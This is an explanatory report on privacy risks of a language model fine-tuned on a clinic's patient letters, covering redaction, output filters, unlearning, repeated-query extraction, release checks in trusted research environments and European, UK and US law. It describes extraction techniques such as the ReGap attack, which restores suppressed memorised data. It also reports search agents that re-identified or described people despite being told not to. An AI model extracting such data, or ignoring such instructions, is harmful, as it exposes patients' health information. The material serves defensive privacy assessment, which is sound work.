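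The clinic can avoid the problem by training the model on the redacted copy instead of the original letters. In Lukas and colleagues' experiment, this protected the names that their software could recognise. If the model needs the original letters, the clinic could keep the redacted copy in a trusted research environment, a secure facility where staff check what leaves. An outside attacker would then need to get a letter's text from another source. Furukawa and Oprea's results for cities suggest that this may not always protect patients, because attackers who knew only the format of the records did as well as those who had the target's redacted record.

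### Filters on the model's answers

A filter checks each answer before the user sees it. In the simplest kind, the clinic keeps a list of patients' names and passages from the letters, and blocks any answer that contains one. This works only if answers that reveal something about a patient repeat words from the training text.

Exact matching against a list of terms fails when the model's output contains the same fact in other words. For example, if a letter names a patient's disease and the output contains only a description of its symptoms and treatment, no term on the list appears in the output. A spelling mistake or a translation can also prevent a match.

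Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, studied a related problem, in which somebody tries to trace a redacted document to its original by searching for phrases that occur in no other document. When they asked a language model to rewrite court cases, about 60% of these phrases survived, but almost none did when they told it which ones to change. Comparing the documents by meaning still ranked the right original first for the vast majority of the rewritten cases. To prevent this, they had to delete about half of the words.

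If the same is true of model answers, a search for exact phrases would catch many long passages the model had reworded by accident, but would miss deliberate rewording. The clinic has all the original letters, so it could compare answers with them by meaning. But its model is meant to write letters that resemble earlier ones, so a strict filter would block many legitimate drafts about patients with similar illnesses, and a loose one would let some copied letters through.

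Both kinds of filter work poorly on short answers. If the neighbour asks whether the beekeeper from the village has the disease and the model answers "yes", the answer contains no words from the letter and means very little without the question. A filter would have to check the question and answer together. It would also have to treat true and false answers alike, because blocking only the true ones would confirm the diagnosis.

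Removing names from answers does not solve this either. Wen and Li tested a comparable restriction by instructing their search agents not to re-identify anyone. The average success rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text achieved. But compliance varied widely between models, from one that never named anyone to one that named someone in 139 of 143 cases. And in 58% of the responses that withheld the name, the model still described the person in detail. One such response gave the speaker's field, the names of two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which would be enough for anyone to look the person up.

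A filter is more promising if the clinic restricts what the model may do. The doctors only need drafts based on notes they supply, so the filter could refuse every question about a person's health that comes without such notes. It would not have to recognise which answers are true. This works only while the clinic runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without the filter.

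### Suppressed details that return

The clinic could also train its finished model to stop giving certain details, for example with the unlearning or preference optimization that Szep and colleagues tested. But a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information needed to produce it, and further training can bring the answer back.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested this by training six models of up to four billion parameters on pairs of names and e-mail addresses from the Enron collection. They then trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text until the models produced fewer of the addresses. At that point, a medium-sized version of GPT-2 could still produce 42 of 100 test addresses from the owners' names.

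In the ReGap attack, the attacker has the model generate addresses for a list of names, then fine-tunes it on the 50 addresses to which it assigns the highest probability, without knowing whether any are correct. Afterwards, GPT-2 produced 63 of the 100 addresses. Across the six models, the gain was 6 to 21 addresses.

Li, Chen and colleagues included a control that many experiments in this field lack. They applied ReGap's parameter changes to a matching model that had never trained on the 100 addresses. That model produced 13 of the addresses both before and after the changes, presumably by guessing from the usual pattern of Enron addresses. ReGap therefore relied on what the original model had learned earlier and seemed to have forgotten, rather than simply teaching it to guess better.

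The attacker did not need to know whose addresses to look for. When the researchers ran ReGap with a list of names that included none of the 100 people, GPT-2 still produced about 57 of their addresses. Even a random choice among the model's candidates raised the number from 42 to 53.

However, the effect weakened sharply when the researchers replaced the e-mail addresses with arbitrary pairings. An address usually contains parts of its owner's name, so practice with other people's addresses can help the model recover it. The beekeeper's diagnosis is more like an arbitrary pairing, because nothing in his name or trade points to the disease, so ReGap is probably a smaller threat to him than to someone whose e-mail address is in the letters.

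Explicit unlearning also resisted ReGap much better than ordinary forgetting did. After the researchers trained a model specifically to suppress the addresses, the attack raised the recovery rate only from 71.0% to 71.3%. With stronger unlearning, the rate stayed at 32.0%. But 71% and 32% of the addresses were already recoverable from these models before the attack, so unlearning had not removed the leak. Li, Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which later fine-tuning restored information that unlearning had targeted.

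In the main experiments, the models lost access to the addresses only as a side effect of training on other text. The results therefore do not show what would happen with a model trained to refuse questions about patients, another common form of suppression.

To use ReGap, an attacker must be able to fine-tune the model and see its token probabilities. The clinic could withhold both from the public, but it might still share the model with another hospital to fine-tune on its own letters. Those letters would have the same format as the clinic's, and training on them might restore some of the information that suppression seemed to have removed. The clinic should therefore test a suppressed model again after trial fine-tuning on similar letters.

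If a detail must not reappear in the model's output, it is safer to delete it from the letters and retrain from the base model. The retrained model then needs new tests for the other patients, because of the side effects that Borkar and colleagues found.

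## Repeated queries and the attacker's certainty

A data file contains the same information however often an attacker reads it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attacker who repeats a question can get a different answer each time. A diagnosis that the clinic's model almost never gives may still appear if the neighbour asks often enough. But the neighbour will also collect many wrong diagnoses, and needs a way to tell which is right.

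### How the chance grows

Suppose the model names the beekeeper's disease with probability p each time the neighbour enters a certain prompt. The chance that a single answer misses it is 1 − p. If the answers are independent, the chance that n answers all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

Pr(the disease appears at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and 1,000 queries, the chance that the disease never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it appears at least once is about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 queries.

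Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this formula to improve on the usual test of extraction, which gives the model the start of a training passage, takes the most probable token at every step, and checks once whether the result matches the rest. They instead calculated how many random attempts a match would take. For 250 Wikipedia passages, the calculation agreed with what the model produced in 1,000 real attempts.

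The usual test, which takes the model's top choice at each step, can miss text that the model reproduces often. In one example, the true continuation was the top choice at 49 of 50 steps and the second choice at the other. The test took the wrong token at that step and never returned to the passage, but random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues tested a model of 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 passages from the Enron e-mails. The usual test extracted 1.3% of them, but with enough queries the figure could reach 9.04%. The usual test can also overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few queries. When a passage counted as extracted only if it had at least an even chance of appearing, reaching 1.3% took more than 17 queries per passage.

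Luck explains little of the success of repeated queries, at least for passages of 50 tokens. When Hayes and colleagues required a 90% chance of success and allowed 500,000 queries per passage, they could extract 4.4% of the training e-mails, compared with 0.3% of e-mails outside the training data. Luck matters much more for short answers, such as the name of a disease, which is usually shorter than ten tokens. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports that a model completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, and about 1.84% of passages from articles written later. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction.

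### Which answer is right

By repeating a question enough times, the neighbour can get a good estimate of the model's probability for each diagnosis, much as if the interface displayed it. If the disease has a probability of 0.34, it will probably be the most frequent answer or close to it. If the probability is 0.001, the disease will appear about once in every 1,000 answers, however many times the neighbour asks, while common illnesses may appear hundreds of times.

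Many studies count an attack as successful if the right answer is among the attacker's top N guesses, and the choice of N makes a large difference to the success rate. The table shows Furukawa and Oprea's results for the medical conversations when the attacker had the target's redacted record.

| Detail | In the top 5 | In the top 25 | In the top 50 | In the base model's top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
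| City | 3.3% | 11.1% | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| E-mail address | 7.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 9.0% |
| Date of birth | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0% |

In most of the successes at N = 50, the correct city was not in the top five. An attacker who picked one of the 50 cities at random would be right less than 0.5% of the time (22.6% ÷ 50). This attacker's precision, the share of claims that are correct, would be far below the success rate in the table.

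A correct diagnosis among 49 wrong ones may therefore disclose very little, unless the diagnoses have something in common. If 45 of the 50 were cancers, the neighbour might reasonably suspect cancer without knowing which kind, as with the k-anonymous group in which every woman had the disease.

Repeated queries are more useful to an attacker who can check each answer elsewhere. Hayes and colleagues point out that phone numbers and credit card numbers can be checked independently, so an attacker who finds the right one after several attempts may do as much harm as one who finds it immediately. For these details, success in the top 50 is a fair measure of risk. A diagnosis is harder to check, because the neighbour would have to ask the beekeeper or someone who has treated him.

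Disclosure control has a model of this kind of checking. El Emam, Dankar and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, studied a Canadian database of harmful reactions to drugs. A national broadcaster had matched one of its records to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, contacted her family and reported on her death. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a record of a man who died at 44 fits four obituaries. Someone who picks one at random has a 25% chance of being right and never learns whether the match was correct. A journalist who cannot risk naming the wrong man has to call the families, some of whom may lie or refuse to answer.

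El Emam and colleagues compared an attacker who gives up after checking one match with an attacker who checks them all. Giving the month of each report instead of the exact date kept the risk from the first attacker low. All the records were at high risk from the second, although the researchers thought the cost made such an attack unlikely. Similarly, the neighbour's list of diagnoses is nearly harmless if checking is expensive but dangerous if it is cheap.

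Suspected matches are often wrong or impossible to confirm. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, calculated that attackers in earlier studies had verified about 23% of their suspected matches. In their own test of an anonymized drug trial report, a team looked for 500 American patients and found six possible matches. Each took about 24 hours of work, and the team had low confidence in all six.

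Attackers can also be more certain than they should be. According to ONS's *Overview of statistical disclosure control*, people who tried to identify individuals in planned census tables were 74% confident in their claims on average, and sometimes 100% confident, even though they knew ONS had altered the data. Branson and colleagues report that only 36% of claims about neighbours were correct in Tudor and colleagues' test on the 2011 census.

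A model's probabilities can help an attacker choose between its answers to a repeated query. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, had a model write 20 continuations for each of 1,000 training passages. With the best method of generating them, the most probable continuation was correct for 50.7% of the passages. More elaborate scores, designed to detect training data, raised this rate only marginally or lowered it. The passages came from a benchmark for extraction contests, so the rate for ordinary text may be much lower.

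Short answers need a different ranking, because the most probable one may simply be common. For cities and dates of birth, Furukawa and Oprea's attacker ranked an answer lower if the model also gave it a high probability after a generic prompt that did not mention the target. The neighbour could similarly look for a diagnosis that the clinic's model gives more often than the base model does. If a disease's probability were 0.00001 in the base model and 0.001 in the clinic's model, it would have risen a hundredfold but would still be far down a list ordered by frequency.

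### Likely to appear, or likelier than before

Liu and colleagues argue that a high probability and a large rise in probability correspond to different risks. Let p₀ be the chance that a model produces a passage without having trained on it, and p₁ the chance after training on it. Differential privacy limits how far p₁ can rise above p₀, and many membership attacks look for such a rise. Liu and colleagues define extraction by p₁ alone, so it occurs whenever the model produces a protected passage, even one that anyone could have guessed.

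They conclude that neither kind of protection implies the other. Even when an attacker's ability to distinguish training records is strictly limited, a model can still output protected text that was probable all along. A model that almost never outputs its training text can still let an attacker detect which records it trained on. Liu and colleagues found e-mail fragments illustrating both cases when they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on the Enron collection.

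Their proof that privacy does not prevent extraction compares two upper limits. Ignoring δ, differential privacy limits a membership attacker's advantage over guessing to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), where 1 is perfect success. It limits p₁ through the reconstruction bound described earlier. The limit on p₁ is the higher of the two whenever

p₀ > (e^ε − 1) / (3e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1 the right side is 24%, and it approaches one third as ε grows. The proof therefore applies to text that a model would often produce anyway, such as a famous line from a novel. A publisher might well object to a model printing that line, but the line is unlike a patient's secret. The proof also compares what the guarantee permits rather than what any model leaks.

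For secrets that are hard to guess, this half of the separation largely disappears. If p₀ is 1%, the condition holds only when ε is below about 0.02, which is lower than the ε of any privately trained model described so far. A random nine-digit record number stays well protected even at ε = 8, as the earlier table showed, and repeated queries do not change that. A thousand different guesses would have a one in a million chance of including the number without the model, and at most about a 0.3% chance with it. This protection assumes that ε covers every record containing the number.

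The gap between memorization and extraction is also widest for these secrets. Training could make the record number a thousand times as likely to appear, from one in a billion to one in a million, and an attacker would still need about a million queries on average to see it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 70B, which had trained on *The Da Vinci Code*. It compared the novel with a later one by the same author, which the model could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything original in the later book, which is evidence that the model had memorized them. But only 12.3% of the text would almost certainly appear within 100,000 queries. The least probable of the memorized passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which at a thousand queries a second would last nearly seven times the age of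 the universe.

Three invented facts from the beekeeper's letter show where the views of disclosure disagree.

| | High blood pressure | Rare disease | Record number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model gives it without his letter | 58% | 0.04% | 1 in a billion |
| Chance with his letter | 60% | 34% | 1 in a million |
| Increase | 1.03 times | 850 times | 1,000 times |
| Average number of queries until it appears | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1 million |

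A measure of absolute risk flags the blood pressure and the rare disease, because the model often outputs both. Liu and colleagues' definition of extraction flags the same two details if the clinic lists both as protected. The counterfactual comparison behind differential privacy flags the disease and the record number, because the letter made both much more probable. Redaction depends on the type of detail, so it would count any appearance of the record number as a failure but would leave the blood pressure and the disease in the letter.

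The blood pressure is a general inference, like the sting allergy in the earlier comparison, and not a disclosure. The record number shows that the model memorized something, but it threatens the patient in practice only if an attacker can send a huge number of queries and check the results. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* proposes counting a passage as extractable only if it is more probable than comparable unseen text and would appear within a realistic number of queries. Of the three facts, only the rare disease clearly meets both conditions.

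### Counting the cost in queries

Liu and colleagues propose measuring protection by the number of queries an attack takes. A model meets their standard at level b if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it produce any protected passage of a given length. That minimum is one query at b = 0, about 1,000 at b = 10, and more than four billion at b = 32. A passage with probability p takes 1/p queries on average, so b is −log₂ p for the most probable protected passage.

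The beekeeper's disease, at 0.34, gives a b of about 1.6. The clinic's model could score no higher even if every other patient's diagnosis took billions of queries to extract. The standard suits a clinic that wants to protect its most exposed patient, but the clinic has to choose the protected passages carefully. If it included the polite sentence that ends every letter, b would fall to zero even though that sentence reveals nothing about any patient.

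The attacker also needs fewer queries if they do not care whose letter appears. With M protected passages, b can drop by as much as log₂ M, which is about 13 for the clinic's 10,000 letters. If each letter took a million queries to extract, an attacker who would accept any of them might need only about 100. Like the neighbour, that attacker would find it hard to tell a genuine letter from an invented one.

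To estimate b, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can adjust how the model picks its words. Many interfaces let users restrict the choice to the k most likely tokens and make the probabilities more or less even. If the right token is the model's r-th choice, no such settings can raise its chance above 1/r. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound for the whole passage:

p₁ ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₙ

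Suppose the first token of the disease's name is the model's 40th most likely token, with a probability of 0.001, and each later token is the most likely one. Ordinary sampling would take 1,000 queries or more, but the bound allows for an attack that takes 40. The bound is deliberately pessimistic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could not choose the best settings for each token without already knowing the answer.

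When the estimate was applied to GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Enron e-mails, membership scores based on the model's raw probabilities correlated fairly closely with the difficulty of extraction. Scores that corrected for how predictable a text was correlated with it much less, which would be expected if they measure the rise in a text's probability instead of its final probability. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether membership attacks predict extraction.

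Repetitive text, such as form e-mails, took few queries to extract, as did distinctive passages that could continue in only a few ways. Training passages took fewer queries than unseen ones, but the difference was generally small, and some unseen passages also took very few. A low query count is therefore not enough to show that a model memorized a passage.

Private training reduced the share of passages that were easy to extract, but lowering ε further did not reduce it by several orders of magnitude, especially for passages of ten tokens. Liu and colleagues see this as supporting their separation. One would also expect this result if many of the remaining passages were easy to predict, because no value of ε stops a model from producing text it can predict from other records.

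### What limits on access achieve

Liu and colleagues also tested defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using text from a collection of books. At b = 32, 20% of the passages were extractable. Training the model to follow instructions, and then to avoid repeating text verbatim, reduced this to 0.4%. Restricting the token probabilities that the interface returns reduced it to 0.03%.

The last reduction comes partly from how the risk is estimated. The estimate applies the pessimistic 1/r limit only to tokens whose probabilities the interface shows and uses the ordinary probability for the rest, so showing fewer tokens automatically lowers the estimated risk. The risk from a real attacker might fall less, because an attacker who controls the sampling settings can change a token's chance of appearing without seeing its probability.

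Limiting the choice of tokens has a more direct effect. When Liu and colleagues allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the share of extractable passages levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 queries. Under that rule, the model can never produce a passage if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40 at its step. But the rule does not protect strongly memorized text, and makes it slightly more probable by removing the alternatives.

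The clinic could go further and have the model always choose the most likely token, so that repeating a prompt gives the same answer every time. But this could make the diagnosis easier to extract. In the earlier example, the first token of the beekeeper's disease has a probability of 0.4. If no other token is more likely, the neighbour would get the diagnosis on every attempt instead of one in three. Otherwise, that prompt would never reveal it, but a reworded prompt might.

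Limiting the total number of queries works well against weak memorization. With p = 0.001 and only a daily limit of 20 queries, the neighbour has a 2% chance of seeing the disease on any given day, but a more than 99% chance of seeing it at least once in 250 days. The clinic also has to know who is asking, or the neighbour can get around the limit by opening more accounts. With p = 0.34, five queries are enough for an 87% chance, so no practical limit would help.

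Hiding the token probabilities makes it harder for the neighbour to recognise the right answer, because noticing a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 would take several thousand answers from each model instead of a few queries. A query limit would then protect the beekeeper even if the disease happened to appear once.

Where attackers can verify a detail, the clinic should also limit how many guesses they can check. For example, if attackers test e-mail addresses on its appointment website and the site locks them out after five failed attempts, they can use only their top five guesses. In Furukawa and Oprea's medical conversations, that limit would have cut the success rate for e-mail addresses from 20.8% to 7.4%.

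## How models are checked before release

The clinic can limit queries and guesses only while it runs the model itself. Before it gives the model to another hospital or publishes it, somebody has to decide whether the model is safe to release. When the records are in a secure research facility, the facility's staff decide. Data protection law also raises the question of whether the model still counts as information about the patients.

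### The Five Safes

Many trusted research environments, where approved researchers analyse confidential records, organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie devised at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the winter of 2002–03. It consists of five questions:

- projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- people: will these researchers use the data responsibly?
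- settings: does the facility prevent unauthorised use?
- data: could the records themselves reveal who someone is?
- outputs: do the results that leave the facility reveal anything about a person?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and strong controls in one area can make up for weak ones in another. Researchers can work with very detailed hospital records because the facility has vetted the researchers and controls the computers they use. Once a model leaves the facility, the facility no longer controls who uses it or where, so protection depends almost entirely on the output check.

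### Why a checker cannot read a model

Output checkers distinguish between safe and unsafe statistics, as Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*. A table of counts is unsafe because any cell may represent a single person, so a checker has to read it. If a researcher asked to export a table of the clinic's diagnoses by village and occupation, the checker would find a count of one for the beekeeper and refuse the request.

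Regression coefficients are safe in practice, apart from exceptions that a checker can easily spot. When a regression estimates how age and illness affect the length of a hospital stay, each coefficient depends on all the patients together. An exception would be a regression whose only variable is 1 for the only beekeeper from the village and 0 for everyone else. If the constant is 4 days and the coefficient is 17, the beekeeper spent exactly 21 days in hospital.

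Ritchie and colleagues explain why checkers cannot treat machine learning models like regressions. They wrote about models trained on structured data and considered language models less suitable for these facilities. Their reasons apply at least as strongly to language models, even though a language model resembles a very large regression in that its parameters depend on all the letters together.

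A large regression might have a hundred coefficients, while a machine learning model can have millions of parameters, usually in a file that no person can read. The extra parameters make it easier for the model to fit exceptional people. Some types of model store training records in the file, and researchers who ask to export one may not know this. A dishonest researcher could also hide records there. A language model can link the beekeeper to his disease even though it doesn't store the letters as such, and a checker couldn't point to any single parameter that holds the link.

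Comparing versions is also easier with a language model than with a regression. Adding one person to a regression changes every coefficient, which normally prevents anyone from working out that person's details from the difference. An attacker with two versions of a language model can compare their outputs instead of their parameters. If the clinic released one version trained with the teacher's letter and a later one without it, the attacker could give both the same prompt and see which diagnosis had become less likely.

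In *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*, Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report interviews with 14 British and six foreign facilities. They found no mature process for checking models, only some manual checking that was probably inadequate. They warn that a model is not safe just because a checker sees nothing disclosive in it.

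The people checking a model also need to agree on what counts as a failure. According to Ritchie and colleagues, computer scientists tend to measure how often attackers are right, while statisticians and data owners do not want anyone even to believe they have identified somebody. Suppose the model falsely tells the neighbour that the beekeeper has HIV. A measure of attack success would count this in the model's favour, but the beekeeper and the clinic would still have a serious problem.

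### Testing the model instead

Checkers cannot assess a model by reading it, so some facilities now test it. SACRO-ML is a set of open-source tools for testing models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced it under its earlier name, AI-SDC, and describes two stages.

In one stage, the tools assess the risk from the training setup. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups and makes a prediction for each. If the settings allow groups of one, the tree can contain the equivalent of a table cell with one patient, and a checker can spot this risk before anyone trains the model. For a language model, the settings to check would include the learning rate and the number of passes through the letters, since both affect memorization.

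In the other stage, the tools run simulated attacks on the finished model and measure how well they work. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* tells users of a research environment in Dundee to expect such attacks on any model they want to remove from it. Such checks take time, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that researchers rarely ask to export a machine learning model, so facilities have time to review each one thoroughly.

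Some of the evidence may be impossible to collect once a model is finished. If the clinic trains on all its letters, it has no comparable patients outside the training data, so it cannot easily tell whether the model has leaked a patient's details or inferred them from general patterns. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore spreads the checks over a whole project. Its framework, RELEASE-AI, has six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements assigns a task to a role, such as the researcher or the facility's operator, and ranks it as something they must, should or could do.

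RELEASE-AI also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak would be. The clinic's model would rank high for severity in any setting, because the letters contain diagnoses. But an attack is much less likely if ten doctors use the model inside the clinic than if anyone can download it, so the model's tier could depend on who receives it.

An earlier poster on the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by type of output. For models that store training records, it recommends anonymizing the data first or letting trusted users query the model through a controlled system without receiving the file. For some other groups, checkers can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks. A fine-tuned language model presumably falls into one of these groups.

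Tools for checking language models are still in development. DARE UK's *TransPECT* describes a 12-month, £422,343 project, led by the University of Edinburgh, on models trained on sensitive free text. The researchers plan to extend SACRO-ML to language models, compare the risks of large models and lightweight alternatives, and test differential privacy and unlearning as defences. The plan does not mention comparing models trained on raw text with models trained on redacted text, so the project may not fill that gap in the evidence on redaction.

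### The clinic asks to export its model

Suppose the clinic keeps its letters in a research environment, trains the model there, and now wants to send the model to a hospital in another region. Its request includes a certificate stating that software masked the patients' names and that staff found no misses in a random sample of 300 names. The certificate covers only part of what the checker needs to know.

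| Checker's question | Evidence needed | What the certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model output patients' names? | Attempts to extract names, checked against the original letters | Most of the answer |
| Can someone who knows a patient learn the diagnosis? | Prompts with facts a neighbour might know, given to models trained with and without that patient's letters | Nothing, if only names are masked |
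| Did repeated or pasted text make some letters easier to extract? | A search for near-copies, with all of a patient's letters grouped together | Nothing |
| What will the other hospital be able to do with the model? | An agreement on access, further training and sharing | Nothing |

To answer the second question, the clinic could train one model on each half of its patients, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did, and compare the two models' results for each patient. This takes two training runs, whereas retraining the model without each patient in turn would take 10,000. The clinic would then need to retrain the full model only for the few patients with the largest differences, leaving out one each time. Models tend to memorize more from smaller training sets, so this comparison would probably overstate the risk somewhat.

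Suppose this test finds 12 patients whose diagnoses the model reveals, including the beekeeper. That is only 0.12% of the patients, so an average would look reassuring. Testing a random sample of 300 patients would miss all 12 about 69% of the time. Sampling works well for checking common errors, such as missed names, but not for finding a few exceptional patients.

The checker should refuse the request. The clinic could then rewrite the identifying details in those 12 letters, retrain from the base model and test again. Alternatively, the facility could keep the model and let the other hospital's doctors query it there, with a filter that rejects any question about a patient unless the doctor includes their own notes.

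### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people whom somebody could identify by means reasonably likely to be used, so it exempts anonymous data. The clinic may still use a model that is not anonymous, but it needs a legal basis and must respect the patients' rights.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB sets two conditions for a model to count as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so the beekeeper alone could cause the clinic's model to fail. The board gives no number for "insignificant".

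The EDPB holds that a model designed to answer questions about people in its training data cannot be anonymous. A clinic chatbot that tells doctors about former patients therefore could not count as anonymous, but a model that only drafts letters might.

For other models, the authorities consider how unusual the records are, what else an attacker could find out, and how much time and money an attack would take. An internal model may need less testing than a public one because fewer people can attack it, but the authorities must also consider what would happen if somebody gained access by mistake. Statistical agencies take a similar approach when they specify an attacker, but the clinic has to cover every reasonably likely attacker.

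### The Hamburg objection

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models store no personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the example of a model splitting the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German and not about anyone called Mia Müller. The commissioner contrasts tokens with vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or their property.

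The commissioner accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but doubts that attacks to extract it count as reasonable means. These attacks take expertise and time, may be illegal, and require the original training data to confirm that an output is real. In one attack the paper cites, 25 million queries cost $200, but the commissioner notes that this excludes the cost of the experts and of comparing the results with terabytes of text.

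The point about confirmation is a good one, because the neighbour may be unable to tell a real diagnosis from an invented one. The point about effort is much weaker for a small fine-tuned model, because the neighbour needs no expertise to type a sentence about a beekeeper and would see the disease in about one answer in three. The argument from tokens would also imply that an ordinary letter stored on a computer contains no personal data, since the computer stores it as numbers too. The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

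The disagreement matters most when a patient wants her data deleted. In the commissioner's view, she has rights over the letters used for training and over what the chatbot outputs about her, but not over the model. If the model is not anonymous under the EDPB's test, her rights could extend to it. In other respects, a clinic in Hamburg would take similar precautions. The commissioner advises organisations to fine-tune on as little personal data as possible, prefer synthetic data where suitable, and use filters to prevent extraction.

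### Anonymous to whom?

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns data that one organisation can link to a person but another perhaps cannot. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymized form without telling the shareholders and creditors that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken the rules.

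The court held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify someone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection. The court sent the case back to the lower court for a new decision.

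The case was about comments, not a model, but the same reasoning could apply to the clinic. Its masked letters remain personal data for the clinic, which has the originals, but might not be personal data for a distant hospital that cannot find out who the beekeeper is. The clinic would still have to tell its patients about the transfer, even if the hospital could not identify any of them. If the clinic put its model online, the recipients would include the neighbour, who might recognise the beekeeper.

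In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The member states rejected the change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymization, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed the Commission's wording, which the EDPS said would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

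Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its position. The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules (*Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy*, 2026). As of December 2026, the existing definition remains in force.

### British and American tests

The UK's data protection regulator recommends a motivated intruder test, which resembles the intruder tests that statisticians run on datasets. The organisation running the test considers whether a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody could do so using the internet, libraries, public records and enquiries. In the basic form of the test, this person has no prior knowledge of the target, has no specialist skills such as hacking, and does not break the law.

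This test reflects the risk from strangers better than the risk from attackers who already know a patient, such as a neighbour, so the clinic would have to test for the second group separately. The result may also go out of date quickly as web-searching language models, like those Wen and Li tested, improve.

In the United States, a hospital can use HIPAA's expert determination instead of Safe Harbor's fixed list. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The rule sets no numerical limit on the risk, and some experts certify data only for a limited period because technology and outside information change.

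Expert determination suits the clinic's problem better than Safe Harbor because the expert can consider the remark about the hives. But an expert who examined only the masked letters would not have tested what the model reveals. Expert determination also focuses on anticipated recipients, which makes it narrower than the EDPB's test. If the clinic shared its model with one hospital under a strict contract, the American expert could concentrate on that hospital, while a European authority would also consider a leak to outsiders.

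### A redaction certificate as evidence

Suppose the clinic tells its data protection authority that the model is anonymous and submits the same certificate as before. The EDPB lists kinds of evidence that authorities may consider, including redaction, differential privacy and attack tests, and says that none is conclusive by itself. The table shows how these three apply to the beekeeper, on the earlier assumption that a model trained without his letter would name his disease in 0.04% of answers.

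| Evidence | Its place in the EDPB's list | What it shows about the beekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction certificate | Preparation of the data | The model probably did not learn his name from the letters |
| Private training with ε = 1 for each patient | Training method | The chance of naming his disease is at most about 0.11% |
| Private training with ε = 8 for each patient | Training method | The chance is at most about 99.97%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing |
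| Simulated attack on the current model | Testing | The neighbour's prompt produces the disease in 34% of answers |
| Filter on answers | Measures on outputs | Queries reveal less, but the filter does not protect the parameters |

The percentages for private training ignore δ and are averages over training runs. They show that differential privacy can provide strong evidence for the EDPB's test, but only if ε is small and the guarantee covers all of a patient's letters. At ε = 8, the clinic would still have to rely on attack tests. The EDPB warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

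The current model fails the condition on queries, so the certificate cannot make it anonymous. The clinic could still use the model to draft letters if it has a valid legal basis and meets the extra conditions for health data. Retraining with ε = 1 would make the case for anonymity much stronger, but would probably make the drafts somewhat worse.

The EDPB also expects the clinic to record which attackers it considered, what measures it took at each stage, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from these records that the clinic took effective measures, it can conclude that the clinic has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a diagnosis from the model.
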